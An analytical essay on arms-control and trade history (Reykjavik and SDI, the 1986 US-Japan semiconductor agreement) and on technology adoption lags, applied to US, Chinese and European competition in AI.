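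The two countries already had one such limit, the 1972 *Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty*, which allowed each only a small defence at fixed sites on land. Article V prohibited developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In a separate agreed statement, the two countries said they would discuss specific limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles", such as lasers.

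Under the narrow reading, Article V applied to new technology as well as old, so the United States could do research on a space laser but could not test one in orbit. The Reagan administration adopted a broad reading in October 1985. It argued that only the agreed statement covered lasers and similar devices, so the United States could develop and test them in space and had to discuss limits only before deploying them. The administration said it would stay within the narrow reading for the time being, but it could change this policy without Soviet consent.

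### Ten years in the laboratory

Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik on 11–12 October 1986. By the last afternoon they agreed on much, according to the texts in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1986). Both sides would have promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for ten years and would have halved their strategic arms by the end of 1991. The Soviet text would then have eliminated the rest by 1996, including bombers, while the American text would have eliminated only ballistic missiles. In the final meeting, however, Reagan said he would be willing to abolish all nuclear weapons.

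Gorbachev and Reagan could not agree on testing space-based defences. Gorbachev wanted to confine the work to laboratories, while Reagan wanted to permit any testing the ABM Treaty allowed, without settling which reading of the treaty was correct. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Gorbachev says he could sign within two minutes if Reagan accepted the restriction. He argued that the Soviet Union could not destroy its missiles while the United States prepared to deploy a defence against whatever was left.

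Reagan compared missile defence to a gas mask, which people would still need after a ban in case somebody cheated. He said he had promised Americans not to give up SDI, and that his critics would accuse him of capitulating over one word. Earlier in the talks he had offered to share the technology. Gorbachev did not believe him, saying that the United States would not even share milking machines.

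Both leaders may have exaggerated how much the restriction would have delayed the programme. Reagan said the United States could not deploy a defence within ten years anyway, and Gorbachev said American scientists had ten years of laboratory work to do. If both were right, the main delay would have come after 1996, when the tests in space began. The political effect might have been greater, because Congress could have lost interest in a programme with nothing to show outside the laboratory.

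The Soviet position softened quickly. On 30 October the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, discussed allowing tests in the air and on the ground but not in space. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) says that Gorbachev was largely accepting Reagan's formula. That seems too strong, since Reagan had refused to give up tests in space. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet adviser Evgeny Velikhov later suggested replacing the laboratory rule with numerical thresholds below which research would be unrestricted.

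In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the link between SDI and a separate agreement on medium-range missiles. Gromyko, by then an elder statesman in the Politburo, had suggested the move at a meeting on 26 February, though he admitted it would be a step backwards. That December, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the resulting Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which contained no limits on SDI.

### Cheaper answers to Star Wars

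Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, uses the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior Soviet official, to explain why the Soviet Union became less worried about the American missile defence programme. At first it set out to match the programme. In July 1985 the government approved two large collections of projects, one for ground-based missile defences and one for weapons in space. It did not commit to deploying any of them, and wanted only to have the necessary technology ready by 1995.

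The defence industry had pushed for the programmes, and many of them were old ideas that could now attract new money. One was *Skif*, an anti-satellite laser that engineers had been working on since 1976. They still had no laser suitable for use in orbit, so they prepared a mock-up with some targeting equipment. After Reykjavik, officials removed the experiments that looked like weapons tests, because these might embarrass Soviet negotiators. The mock-up took off on 15 May 1987, but a software error kept it from reaching orbit. Work on Skif had stopped by September.

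Two days after Reykjavik, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat an American missile defence instead of copying it. The defence industry presented its proposals in July 1987. Engineers could shorten the time a missile's engines burned, which would leave less time to attack it, or rotate the missile so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. They could also add decoys, manoeuvring warheads and heat-absorbing coatings. Other projects were meant for attacking American satellites directly.

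One proposal would have given the large R-36M2 missile eight second stages instead of one. A defence against 300 such missiles would then have faced 2,400 targets soon after launch. The designers estimated that this change would not greatly reduce the weight each missile could carry. Most of the countermeasures used proven technology and, according to Podvig, were relatively inexpensive.

The Soviet Union did not put the missile countermeasures into service, so estimates of their effectiveness rest on Soviet calculations rather than experience. The calculations are plausible because the attacker had the easier problem. A decoy only needs to look like a warhead, whereas an orbital laser has to find, track and destroy its target within minutes. The Soviet Union could also wait to see which defences the United States built before choosing how to defeat them, and could make the necessary changes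 when it replaced its missiles in the 1990s.

The dates complicate Podvig's argument that the countermeasures gave Soviet leaders the confidence to drop SDI as an issue. Gorbachev separated negotiations on medium-range missiles from SDI in February 1987, five months before the detailed countermeasures programme was ready. But his scientists had told him before Reykjavik that decoys and extra warheads could defeat missile defences cheaply. The July programme probably strengthened a judgement he had already begun to make.

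Podvig also disputes the popular claim that SDI forced the Soviet Union into a technological race it could not afford. Few of the Soviet projects were new, most never went beyond paper research, and the most expensive ones had begun before Reagan's speech. Military spending was a heavy burden, but he finds no evidence that the response to SDI made it much heavier. Matching the American programme in full might have been ruinous, but the Soviet Union did not try to do so.

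### What held SDI back

Soviet diplomacy did not obtain the laboratory restriction, but the United States never deployed the defence Reagan had described, partly because of Congress. In most years Congress gave the programme roughly a fifth to a third less money than the administration requested. In 1987 Senator Sam Nunn, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, rejected the broad reading of the ABM Treaty after studying the record of its ratification. Congress then refused to fund tests that would breach the narrow reading.

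Soviet diplomats deserve some credit for this, mainly for their work in 1972. Nunn could hold the administration to the treaty because the Senate had approved it. He was defending the Senate's power over treaties as well as a limit on missile defence. The laboratory rule had no such support, and Reagan could portray it as a new concession to Moscow. A follower may find it easier to preserve an old limit that people in the leading country have reasons to defend than to win a stricter one.

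Technical difficulties would have slowed the programme even with more money. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that scientists needed at least another decade of research to find out whether laser and particle-beam defences could work. A few years earlier, a Soviet commission led by Velikhov had reached a similar view and expected no prototype weapons before about 2000. The United States scaled the programme back after the Cold War and gave up the idea of a shield against a large Soviet attack.

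Dropping the demand helped Soviet diplomacy more than pressing it had. The 1987 treaty removed existing American missiles from Europe that could have reached Soviet territory within minutes, whereas the demand at Reykjavik concerned weapons that might never work. The Soviet Union gave up much more in return, destroying 1,846 missiles to the Americans' 846. It also gave up the newly deployed Oka, a shorter-range missile (National Security Archive, 2019).

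### Racing, countering and asking for restraint

Baruch had said in 1946 that no adequate defence against the atomic bomb existed. Stalin had no cheap technical way to make American bombs useless, so he needed his own to end the monopoly. The campaign for a ban took little effort and did not interfere with the crash programme. If the campaign had succeeded, the United States would have lost its bombs while Soviet scientists kept working on theirs unobserved. American officials had good reason to see it as a way for the Soviet Union to gain time.

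Gorbachev's request was more credible because he offered intrusive limits and large cuts, and because his own laser and anti-satellite programmes would have come under the same restriction. Podvig suggests that Gorbachev wanted his own programmes restricted. Soviet political leaders found it difficult to refuse their defence industry while the Americans were pressing ahead, so restraining SDI would also have helped them restrain spending at home. Russia's war minister had proposed a pause on new field guns in 1898 for a similar reason, to avoid paying for them.

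However, Gorbachev wanted the missile cuts anyway, and Podvig finds no evidence that Moscow ever considered trading its missiles for limits on SDI. Gorbachev delayed those cuts by insisting on the laboratory rule, which was meant to stop tests of weapons that his own experts did not expect to see for more than a decade. Countermeasures let him drop that demand because they did not require American agreement, and the Soviet Union would have to pay for most of them only if the American defence turned out to work.

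## The 1986 chip agreement between the United States and Japan

By the mid-1980s the United States had lost its lead in memory chips to Japan. Unlike the Soviet Union, it then obtained a signed promise from the leader to hold back. The main product at issue was *DRAM* (dynamic random access memory), the chip that holds the data a computer is working on. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) reports that the American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70% in 1978 to 20% in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30% to 75%.

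DRAM chips from different companies are interchangeable, so buyers choose on price and reliability. Japanese firms spent about 28% of their sales on plant and equipment between 1978 and 1985, against 16% for American firms. Many had close ties to large banks and could keep building factories during recessions, so they had capacity ready when demand recovered. In 1981 a Hewlett-Packard representative reported that the company had found far fewer defects in Japanese chips than in American ones. The Japanese government also put $200 million into joint research, a sum Irwin considers modest.

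Demand for chips slumped in late 1984, and by October 1985 Intel, Mostek and National Semiconductor had announced that they would stop making DRAMs. Texas Instruments and Micron Technology, a small company in Idaho, were the only American firms that kept making them for sale to others. Most of the industry that the agreement was supposed to protect had therefore left the market before the two countries signed it in 1986.

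### Price floors and a side letter

In June 1985 Micron accused Japanese firms of dumping, which in American trade law means selling goods abroad for less than "fair value". In December the Commerce Department opened a second case, on newer DRAMs, without a company's complaint. It announced preliminary dumping margins averaging about 40%, and importers would have had to pay matching duties. This did not prove that the Japanese firms were losing money, because fair value included a profit of at least 8%. The American industry association had also complained that Japan's own market was closed to foreign chips. Japan settled to avoid the duties and other sanctions, and the two governments signed a five-year agreement on 2 September 1986.

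The Commerce Department suspended its cases, and in return Japanese firms agreed not to sell DRAMs in the United States below a price floor. The department calculated a separate floor for each company from that company's costs, so an efficient producer could still undercut the others. According to Flamm (1993), the floor for each quarter was the company's projected cost for the previous quarter, based on actual costs one quarter before that.

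The price floors were too high because they relied on old cost figures, and chips quickly become cheaper to make. By the industry's rule of thumb, a chip's cost falls by 28% each time a company doubles the total number it has made. A company that had doubled its total since the quarter used for its floor would have had to charge 39% more than its current cost. The department issued the first floors in August 1986, and by late September the American price of a 256K DRAM, which stores about 256,000 bits, had almost doubled.

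Flamm's simulations suggest another problem with cost-based floors. In the version he finds most realistic, competing firms sell a DRAM below its average cost for about the first third of its commercial life, though none is trying to drive out the others. They accept early losses because production gets cheaper with experience. A floor based on average cost prohibits this ordinary behaviour as well as predatory pricing.

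The agreement also covered sales to other countries, though less clearly. American chipmakers did not want Japanese firms to undercut them in Europe and Asia, and American computer makers would have suffered if chips had been expensive only in the United States. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) therefore agreed to monitor costs and prices on exports to other countries. American officials took this as a promise to stop dumping in those markets, but MITI later denied making such a promise.

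A secret side letter covered the Japanese market, where foreign firms had an 8.5% share. In *The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter* (1986), Japan recognised the American industry's "expectation" that this share would rise to "at least slightly above 20 percent" within five years. Japan said this could happen but would depend partly on competition and on the foreign firms' own sales efforts. The United States treated the figure as a commitment, although it could not show the letter publicly.

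### The tariffs of 1987

MITI could not legally order companies to make fewer chips, but it published demand forecasts and urged firms to keep production close to them. In January 1987 it also began requiring export licences for chip shipments worth more than ¥50,000, down from ¥1 million, according to *Japan* (1988), a panel report from GATT, the international trade body. Licence applications almost doubled, which caused delays. In February MITI recommended a 10% cut in DRAM output.

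Many firms evaded the controls at first. Traders reportedly bought chips cheaply in Asia and smuggled them into the United States through Canada or Mexico. A car boot was said to hold about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 a chip would have been worth $50,000 a trip.

On 17 April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. The Los Angeles Times' *Remains Adamant on Sanctions* describes them as the first American tariffs since the Second World War to retaliate against allegedly unfair Japanese trade practices. The administration attributed $135 million to dumping in other countries and $165 million to lack of progress on market access. It chose products that the big Japanese chipmakers exported and that Americans could mostly buy elsewhere. A tariff on chips would have hurt American computer makers.

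The tariffs strengthened MITI by giving Japanese firms a reason to follow its advice, and some MITI officials were reportedly pleased. Prices in other countries rose to American levels, and by November the United States had lifted the $135 million portion of the tariffs. The rest stayed in place until the two governments renewed the agreement in 1991.

Progress on the 20% share was slower, and the two governments disagreed on how to measure it. During the renewal talks, Tech Monitor reported that foreign firms had 19% of the market by Japan's count and 13% by the American count, which left out chips that IBM shipped to its own Japanese subsidiary. The share reached 20.2% at the end of 1992, more than a year late, and slipped to nearly 18% in mid-1993. Irwin attributes the gains mostly to MITI's pressure on Japanese buyers and to American firms' larger presence in Japan. The share target was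 probably the more useful half of the agreement for American chipmakers outside the DRAM business.

### Who collected the higher prices

DRAMs normally become much cheaper within a few years of their introduction. Instead, the price of the 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, and prices for immediate delivery roughly quadrupled in early 1988. Market analysts estimated that Japanese producers made $1.2 billion in 1988 on 1-megabit DRAMs alone. Irwin also cites a rough estimate that, overall, the agreement earned foreign producers $835 million and American producers $260 million, and cost American buyers $1.2 billion.

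The leader gained because the agreement used price floors instead of duties. For example, a 40% duty on a $2.50 chip would have added $1 to the price, and the American government would have collected it. A floor of $3.50 would have cost the buyer the same, but the Japanese manufacturer would have kept the extra dollar. In Salop and Scheffman's theory, a firm raises its rivals' costs, so the rivals get no such windfall.

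The price floors cannot have caused the whole rise, because American contract prices were well above them from late 1987 to late 1989. Computer sales had recovered, and manufacturers may have underestimated demand. But MITI had also been telling firms in 1987 to restrain production and investment, which left them with less capacity when demand recovered. Irwin blames both the surge in demand and the production cuts.

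A comparison with *EPROMs*, memory chips that keep their contents when the power is off, supports this explanation. The agreement set floors for EPROMs too, but their prices did not jump in the same way. American firms had never left that market, so Japanese firms could not create a shortage by producing less.

American chipmakers argued instead that Japanese firms had deliberately driven them out of the market and were now exploiting a monopoly. They pointed out that Japanese firms had begun coordinating cuts in 1985, before the agreement. Flamm replies that those cuts began after Japanese politicians, worried about American complaints, had pressed the firms to export less. When three firms tried to hold back production in 1981 without government help, two competitors increased theirs and the attempt failed.

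With the 1986 agreement, the American government helped its Japanese rivals cooperate better and stop competing with one another. MITI collected detailed figures on every firm's production. A participant told Flamm about informal meetings at which managers from the major companies had printouts of one another's output and capacity. In 1989, after the Japanese government had given up its more visible controls, the firms cut production even though prices were still above the floors. *The US-Japan Semiconductor Agreement* similarly concludes from economic theory that the price floor forced firms to reduce capacity and turned the market into a cartel.

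### Micron, Texas Instruments and the Korean firms

The agreement helped Micron and Texas Instruments, the two American firms still selling DRAMs. Micron's sales in 1988 were six times as high as in 1986, and DRAMs may have supplied 60% of Texas Instruments' profits. The agreement did not bring back the American firms that had left the market. In 1989 several American companies planned a joint DRAM manufacturer, U.S. Memories, but they could not raise enough money, large buyers such as Apple would not commit to future purchases, and the project collapsed in January 1990.

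The South Korean producers Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai could sell at the higher world price without accepting any of the restrictions. Flamm estimates that each 1% rise in the price of 1M DRAMs reduced demand by about 1.5%. At that rate, if Japanese firms made 80% of the world's chips and cut their output by 10%, the price would rise by about 6%. A Korean firm that sold the same number of chips as before would earn about 6% more revenue. The Japanese firms' revenue would fall by about 5%, so their profits would rise only if making fewer chips saved them more than that.

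Flamm's figures, which count production by the nationality of the company, show how the market changed.

| Year | 256K: Japan | 256K: US | 256K: South Korea | 1M: Japan | 1M: US | 1M: South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 82% | 15% | 2% | 99% | 1% | 0% |
| 1987 | 66% | 24% | 9% | 88% | 6% | 2% |
| 1988 | 64% | 28% | 7% | 70% | 14% | 11% |
| 1989 | 62% | 25% | 10% | 60% | 21% | 15% |

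Some decline in Japan's share was normal, since the first producers of any new chip lose share as others start making it. But Japan's share of 256K production fell by only three percentage points in 1986, then by 16 in 1987, the year of MITI's cuts. American firms gained nine of those points and Korean firms seven. In the first few years, the United States, the follower that had asked for the restraint, therefore gained at least as much market share as the Korean firms outside the agreement. The Korean firms gained more over the longer term, and Samsung had overtaken Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM producer by the time Irwin wrote.

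### The yen, Korean factories and processors

The yen was rising when the agreement took effect. In the summer of 1985, at about 240 yen to the dollar, a chip that cost 480 yen to make cost $2. A year later, at about 155, it cost $3.10. This would have raised dollar prices and helped Japan's competitors even without an agreement. But the stronger yen does not explain why large buyers abroad paid substantially more than large buyers in Japan in 1988. That gap fits better with reports that Japanese firms had guidelines for how many chips to export to each region.

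Korean firms had also invested before they could have known about the agreement. They made 4% of the world's 64K DRAMs in 1985 and 10% in 1986. Their share of each chip's world production first reached about a tenth seven years after introduction for the 64K, five years for the 256K and three years for the 1M. The Korean lag was already shrinking when Japan cut back. Irwin claims that higher prices sped up Korean entry, which is more plausible than the claim that they caused it.

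American chipmakers' later success owed little to the DRAM price floors. Almost a year before the agreement, Intel had announced that it would leave the DRAM business. Intel and other American firms concentrated on products that were harder to copy, such as processors. Sales of these and related chips grew by more than 20% a year from 1988 to 1992, while growth in memory chip sales slowed to about 7%. Irwin argues that Japanese competition pushed American firms towards the more profitable business. If so, slowing Japan earlier might have kept them in DRAMs.

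The agreement restricted Japanese firms' sales more than their research. They remained free to develop the next generation of DRAMs, and their extra profits could help pay for it. A restraint on research would not have given them those profits. Korean firms could gain so quickly only because computer makers were able to replace Japanese DRAMs with Korean ones. The case is therefore a better guide to limits on selling AI services, where customers can switch suppliers, than to limits on training new models or developing weapons.

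In April 1992 Micron filed a dumping complaint against the Korean producers. The Commerce Department set Samsung's preliminary dumping margin at 87.4%. South Korea offered an agreement similar to Japan's, with monitored export prices and more access to its market, but Micron opposed it and the American government let the case continue. After the Korean firms supplied their actual costs, the department reduced Samsung's margin to 0.74%.

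## Leading in use without leading in invention: from electricity to AI

American and Japanese chipmakers competed to make memory chips, but most companies that gained from cheap memory didn't make chips. They bought computers and reorganised their work around them, which usually took years. This *adoption lag*, the time between a technology becoming available and its wide use in an economy or army, is often much longer than the diffusion delay. A follower with a shorter adoption lag can get more out of a technology than the country that invented it.

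### Electric motors in old factories

Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the economic historian Paul David in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Their share took roughly another twenty years to reach half, and factory productivity did not surge until the 1920s.

Many factories first replaced their steam engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. This saved some fuel, but the machines still had to stand close to the shafts, and a whole line of shafts had to turn even if only one machine was in use. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, place machines in the order the work required, and repair one section without stopping the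 others.

A new layout usually meant a new building, so an owner with a sound steam-powered factory had good reason to wait. Industries that were already expanding tended to electrify first. Engineers and architects also had to learn to design the new plants. David estimated that the spread of electric motors could explain about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

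In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach 166 countries. On average, a technology arrived 45 years after its invention, though newer technologies arrived faster. They inferred arrival dates from later growth in each technology's use, so the 45 years does not include the time a technology took to become widely used. Differences in adoption accounted for at least a quarter of the differences in income per person. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in how soon they got new technologies but widened in how intensively they used them.

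### The United States, Germany and Britain

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, uses this kind of evidence to build a theory of great-power competition. *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of the book by Wellisz (2024), contrasts Ding's theory with the "leading sectors" theory, in which countries rise by dominating a few important new industries. Ding argues that broad adoption of *general-purpose technologies* matters more. His *China's AI Implementation Gap* defines these as technologies that keep improving, come to be used throughout the economy, and depend on further inventions in the industries that use them. Electricity, for example, needed redesigned factories and later refrigerators and washing machines.

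Ding's main test is the second industrial revolution, from 1870 to 1914. The United States became the largest industrial power, although the leading-sectors theory would favour Germany, which dominated synthetic dyes and was very strong in electrical equipment. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through almost all branches of American industry.

Makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars all needed to cut metal precisely, so a toolmaker that solved a problem for one could sell the solution to the rest. In the 1860s, the Rhode Island firm Brown & Sharpe developed a milling machine to cut the grooves in drill bits for musket production, and the machine proved useful in many other trades. Companies that bought such machines needed people who could set them up and redesign products around them.

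Ding argues that the United States was better at training engineers in large numbers. The Morrill Act of 1862 gave states federal land to fund colleges that taught agriculture and engineering. In *America by Design* (1977), the historian David Noble counted six engineering colleges in 1862 and 126 in 1917. They produced about 100 graduates a year in 1870 and 4,300 by the First World War. Germany had excellent technical universities, and British inventors had created many of the early machine tools, but Ding's claim is more about the number of ordinary engineers and their connections to industry than about the quality of a country's best engineers.

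Angus Maddison's estimates of output per person, in 1990 dollars, broadly fit the theory.

| Country | 1870 | 1913 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 3,190 | 4,921 | 1.0% |
| United States | 2,445 | 5,301 | 1.8% |
| Germany | 1,839 | 3,648 | 1.6% |

Unlike Germany, the United States overtook Britain, but output per person grew almost as fast in Germany as in the United States. Total American output grew 5.3-fold over the period and German output 3.3-fold, and about four-fifths of that difference came from faster population growth. The United States also had plentiful raw materials, a huge domestic market, and high wages that made machines worth buying. The comparison with Britain therefore supports Ding's argument better than the comparison with Germany, but neither comparison separates the effect of engineering colleges from other causes.

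A narrow lead in invention could also matter a great deal in war. The British blockade of 1914 cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate, which it needed for explosives. In 1913 the chemical company BASF had opened a plant that made ammonia from nitrogen in the air. This process helped Germany keep fighting for four years, without first having to spread to many other industries.

### Months of lead and years of adoption

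Suppose a technology takes A_L months to come into wide use in the leader's economy and A_F months in the follower's, and the follower gets it D months late. The follower reaches wide use first if

D + A_F < A_L

If a follower gets a technology six months after the leader, but takes eight years to adopt it while the leader takes ten, the follower reaches widespread use eighteen months sooner. Halving the six-month diffusion delay would gain the follower another three months, while cutting its adoption time by a tenth would gain almost ten months. A follower in this position has little reason to spend diplomatic effort on slowing the leader's research.

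The conclusion changes if adoption is fast. A follower that adopts 20% faster than the leader makes up for a six-month delay only if the leader's adoption lag is longer than 30 months. If companies in the leading country can widely adopt a new model within a year, the leader's head start outweighs the follower's quicker adoption.

There are good reasons to expect a long lag. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI use in safety-critical fields runs decades behind invention. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. An organisation that has seen failures like this will want to test the next tool slowly, even if the model behind it is good.

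Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a fuller version of the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set mostly by people and organisations. For example, AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs while clinical trials still take years, so they ask how regulators could make testing faster and more efficient. On this view, a country can shorten its adoption lag through reform, but will lengthen it if it merely protects its existing professions and procedures. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a follower should have good models to adopt.

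AI research is the most important possible exception, because a company that builds a model can give it to its own researchers months before release, without rebuilding a factory or waiting for a regulator. If the model helps them produce a better one, the company's lead can grow before the rest of the economy has adopted either model. In Gan's takeoff scenario, most of the progress comes in the last six months, so a follower six months behind would still have most of the progress left to make when the leader finished.

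Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They gave agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence that those agents could not replace a research team, but weaker evidence against a large speed-up, since a laboratory can assign the checkable parts to AI and leave the rest to its staff. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic suggests that something like this had begun by late 2026.

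A sudden military advantage would not need wide adoption either. If a model could break into an opponent's networks, a single agency could use it within days. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, doubts that the first country to build human-level AI would gain a lasting advantage of this sort. He points to the short life of the American nuclear monopoly and notes that armed forces are slow to adopt new technology. Certifying a model for classified American use can take more than twelve months. He cites reports that planners of American operations against Iran in 2026 used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model about 20 months old. If a military takes twenty months to put a new model into use, an opponent whose laboratories are six months behind could have an equivalent model in use first by taking less than fourteen.

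Graylin's argument about cyberattacks is less convincing. He says Anthropic's Mythos model had only a brief advantage because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well. Both companies are American, so we can't infer from this example how soon a Chinese laboratory could match Mythos. Graylin also compares the United States to a hunter who goes after a stag alone and catches nothing, while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to work. In the stag hunt game, catching a stag takes two hunters. But a laboratory able to build superhuman AI would not need China's help, so the comparison assumes that the American project will fail.

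For growth in ordinary industries, the evidence favours those who stress adoption. Their case is much weaker for AI research and cyberattacks, where a few organisations can adopt a model quickly and gain a lot from it.

### China's AI Plus plan

China's government has made widespread use of AI a national target. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) covers six fields: science, industry, consumption, daily welfare, government and international cooperation. It calls for AI agents and "smart terminals" (including AI phones, connected cars and robots) to exceed 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

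As USSC's *Intelligent everything* points out, the plan does not say how to measure penetration. China could meet the target by counting every new phone with a built-in assistant, even if most owners ignored the assistant. A target for the share of factories that had reorganised their work around AI would be far harder to meet. The 2027 figure is therefore better evidence of the government's priorities than of what Chinese companies will do.

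Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House of Representatives committee that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve a wide range of industries and services, and are not aiming for human-level AI as such. Gong Ke, a Chinese engineer and former university president, made a similar point in a January 2026 transcript, Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. He said the plan mentions neither human-level AI nor chips, and that the government puts more emphasis on adoption. He was wrong about chips, since the State Council calls for breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters. China is trying to improve both its own research and its adoption.

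Local governments turn the national goals into projects. Liuzhou, a car-manufacturing centre, invested 200 million yuan in the robot maker UBTECH to bring its robots into local supply chains, according to Harvard D3. By early 2026 the internet regulator had registered 1,177 generative AI services, nearly a quarter of them from organisations linked to the state. A separate plan for manufacturing, the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by CSET, provides for 1,000 benchmark enterprises. Programmes like these can pay for the first installations, but other companies will install the machines only if they are worth their cost without a subsidy.

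Chinese consumer AI products have moved quickly. Shen (2026), in *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued*, reports that executives and investors put China ahead in everyday uses of AI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes a phone from ByteDance and ZTE whose assistant can operate apps for its owner, but notes that such phones have had trouble getting access to major apps like WeChat. An assistant that cannot use the country's main messaging app loses much of its value, and a better model would not fix that.

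Fast adoption also has political risks. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the plan could bring both rapid growth and more social unrest. A government worried about unrest might slow adoption just as AI began to affect many jobs.

### Comparing the use of AI

Surveys do not give a simple ranking, partly because each counts something different.

| Place | Share using AI | Who and what the figure counts |
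|---|---|---|
| China | 42.8% | Whole population; generative AI in the six months to December 2025 |
| China | 16.3% | People; Microsoft's estimate of generative AI use in 2025 |
| United States | 54.6% | Working-age adults; generative AI, 2025 |
| United States | about 9% | Firms; AI used to produce goods or services in the past two weeks, mid-2025 |
| European Union | 20% | Firms with ten or more employees; any of several AI technologies, 2025 |

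China Innovation Watch concludes that China is behind by comparing figures that cover different age groups. Its 42.8% for China is a share of the whole population, including children and the elderly, while its 54.6% for the United States leaves them out. About 60% of Chinese people are aged 16 to 59. If nine in ten of China's 602 million users were in that range, about 64% of the age group would have used generative AI, more than in the United States. Chinese use was also growing much faster, with 353 million more users than a year earlier.

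By contrast, Microsoft, using the same method for both countries, put AI use at 16.3% in China and 28.3% in the United States. The Wire China takes the Chinese figure as a sign of weak demand, since users there have plenty of capable tools. It also notes that internet companies build AI into their existing products, which can inflate user counts by including people who never sought it out. Microsoft bases its estimates on adjusted data from its own products and may miss people who use AI mainly through Chinese phone apps. China could plausibly be behind or ahead in individual use, depending on how much weight casual users are given.

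Figures for companies are less reliable. *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, an issue of Ding's newsletter ChinAI, relays a Chinese commentator's claim that 78% of American companies use AI and at most 15% of Chinese ones do. Ding traced the 78% to the consultancy McKinsey but found no source for the 15%. McKinsey's survey was global and included many large companies, so it does not measure the typical American firm. The 9% in the table comes from the US Census Bureau, which surveys firms of all sizes and asks a much narrower question. The European figure, from the statistics agency Eurostat, is up from 13.5% in 2024. It leaves out the smallest firms, which use AI least, so it does not show that Europe is ahead of the United States.

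China also counts *tokens*, the fragments of words that models process. SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage* gives a total of 140 trillion a day. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among models, handles about three trillion a day. Chinese models account for roughly one trillion of those, much of it from developers overseas. Their popularity on OpenRouter, which Graylin cites as evidence of China's success in spreading AI, is therefore better evidence of exports than of use at home. Tokens are also a poor measure of economic value, because an agent that fails repeatedly at a task can use more of them than one that succeeds on the first try.

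### Ding's doubts about China

Ding concludes in his book that the United States is better placed than China to train the workforce AI requires, even though China's government shares his emphasis on use. Ding distinguishes a country's capacity to innovate from its capacity to spread innovations, and thinks China is weaker at the second. Mobile payments and high-speed rail spread quickly there, but he considers them exceptions.

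Much of Ding's evidence concerns earlier digital technology. China ranked 83rd on an international index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places behind the United States. In 2018 more than 85% of American firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate. Chinese state-owned companies worried about data security, while censorship and data-storage rules made foreign cloud services hard to use. He also reports that China had less than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and that between 2015 and 2019 the United States produced more than twice as many AI papers coauthored by university and industry researchers as China did.

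Most of these figures predate ChatGPT, and some of the obstacles may matter less now. A small company can use an AI service on a phone without hiring a specialist, and open-weight models let a state-owned company keep its data on its own machines. But companies still have to change how they work, and a country that was slow to digitise its factories has fewer records for an AI system to learn from. More robots might help, and according to Graylin, China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations, which suggests that it can get new technology into its factories.

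### Europe as a "smart second mover"

Some Europeans want to apply the same reasoning to Europe, which has few frontier developers. *The smart second mover*, a post co-written by Saa-Requejo on the blog Silicon Continent, argues that Europe should stop trying to match American and Chinese models and concentrate on using them. Europe pays two to three times as much for energy as the United States, and its planning rules make building difficult. But it has a large market, an educated workforce, and strong machinery, drug and car industries. The post compares Europe's position to that of America and Germany when Britain led in the nineteenth century.

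Under the proposal, Europe would remove some of its rules on deploying AI and require suppliers to use standard interfaces so that customers could switch between models. This requirement is based on a European directive that forced banks to open their systems to other payment companies. Industries would pool anonymised production and health data, governments would subsidise companies that build AI into their work, and member states would run controlled trials of different kinds of AI-era education.

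Saa-Requejo and his co-author concede that users might not keep the gains. Apple and Google control the software on most phones, and European telecoms companies ended up merely carrying other companies' data. Spotify and SAP, however, built large businesses on foreign platforms because they had something of their own that rivals could not easily copy. Saa-Requejo and his co-author also warn against ending up like European hotels, which pay up to 30% in fees to a booking platform. One reader of their post objected that such platforms had helped small hotels start selling online. The high fees show why a customer benefits from having several suppliers, but they do not prove that the hotels would have been better off without the platform.

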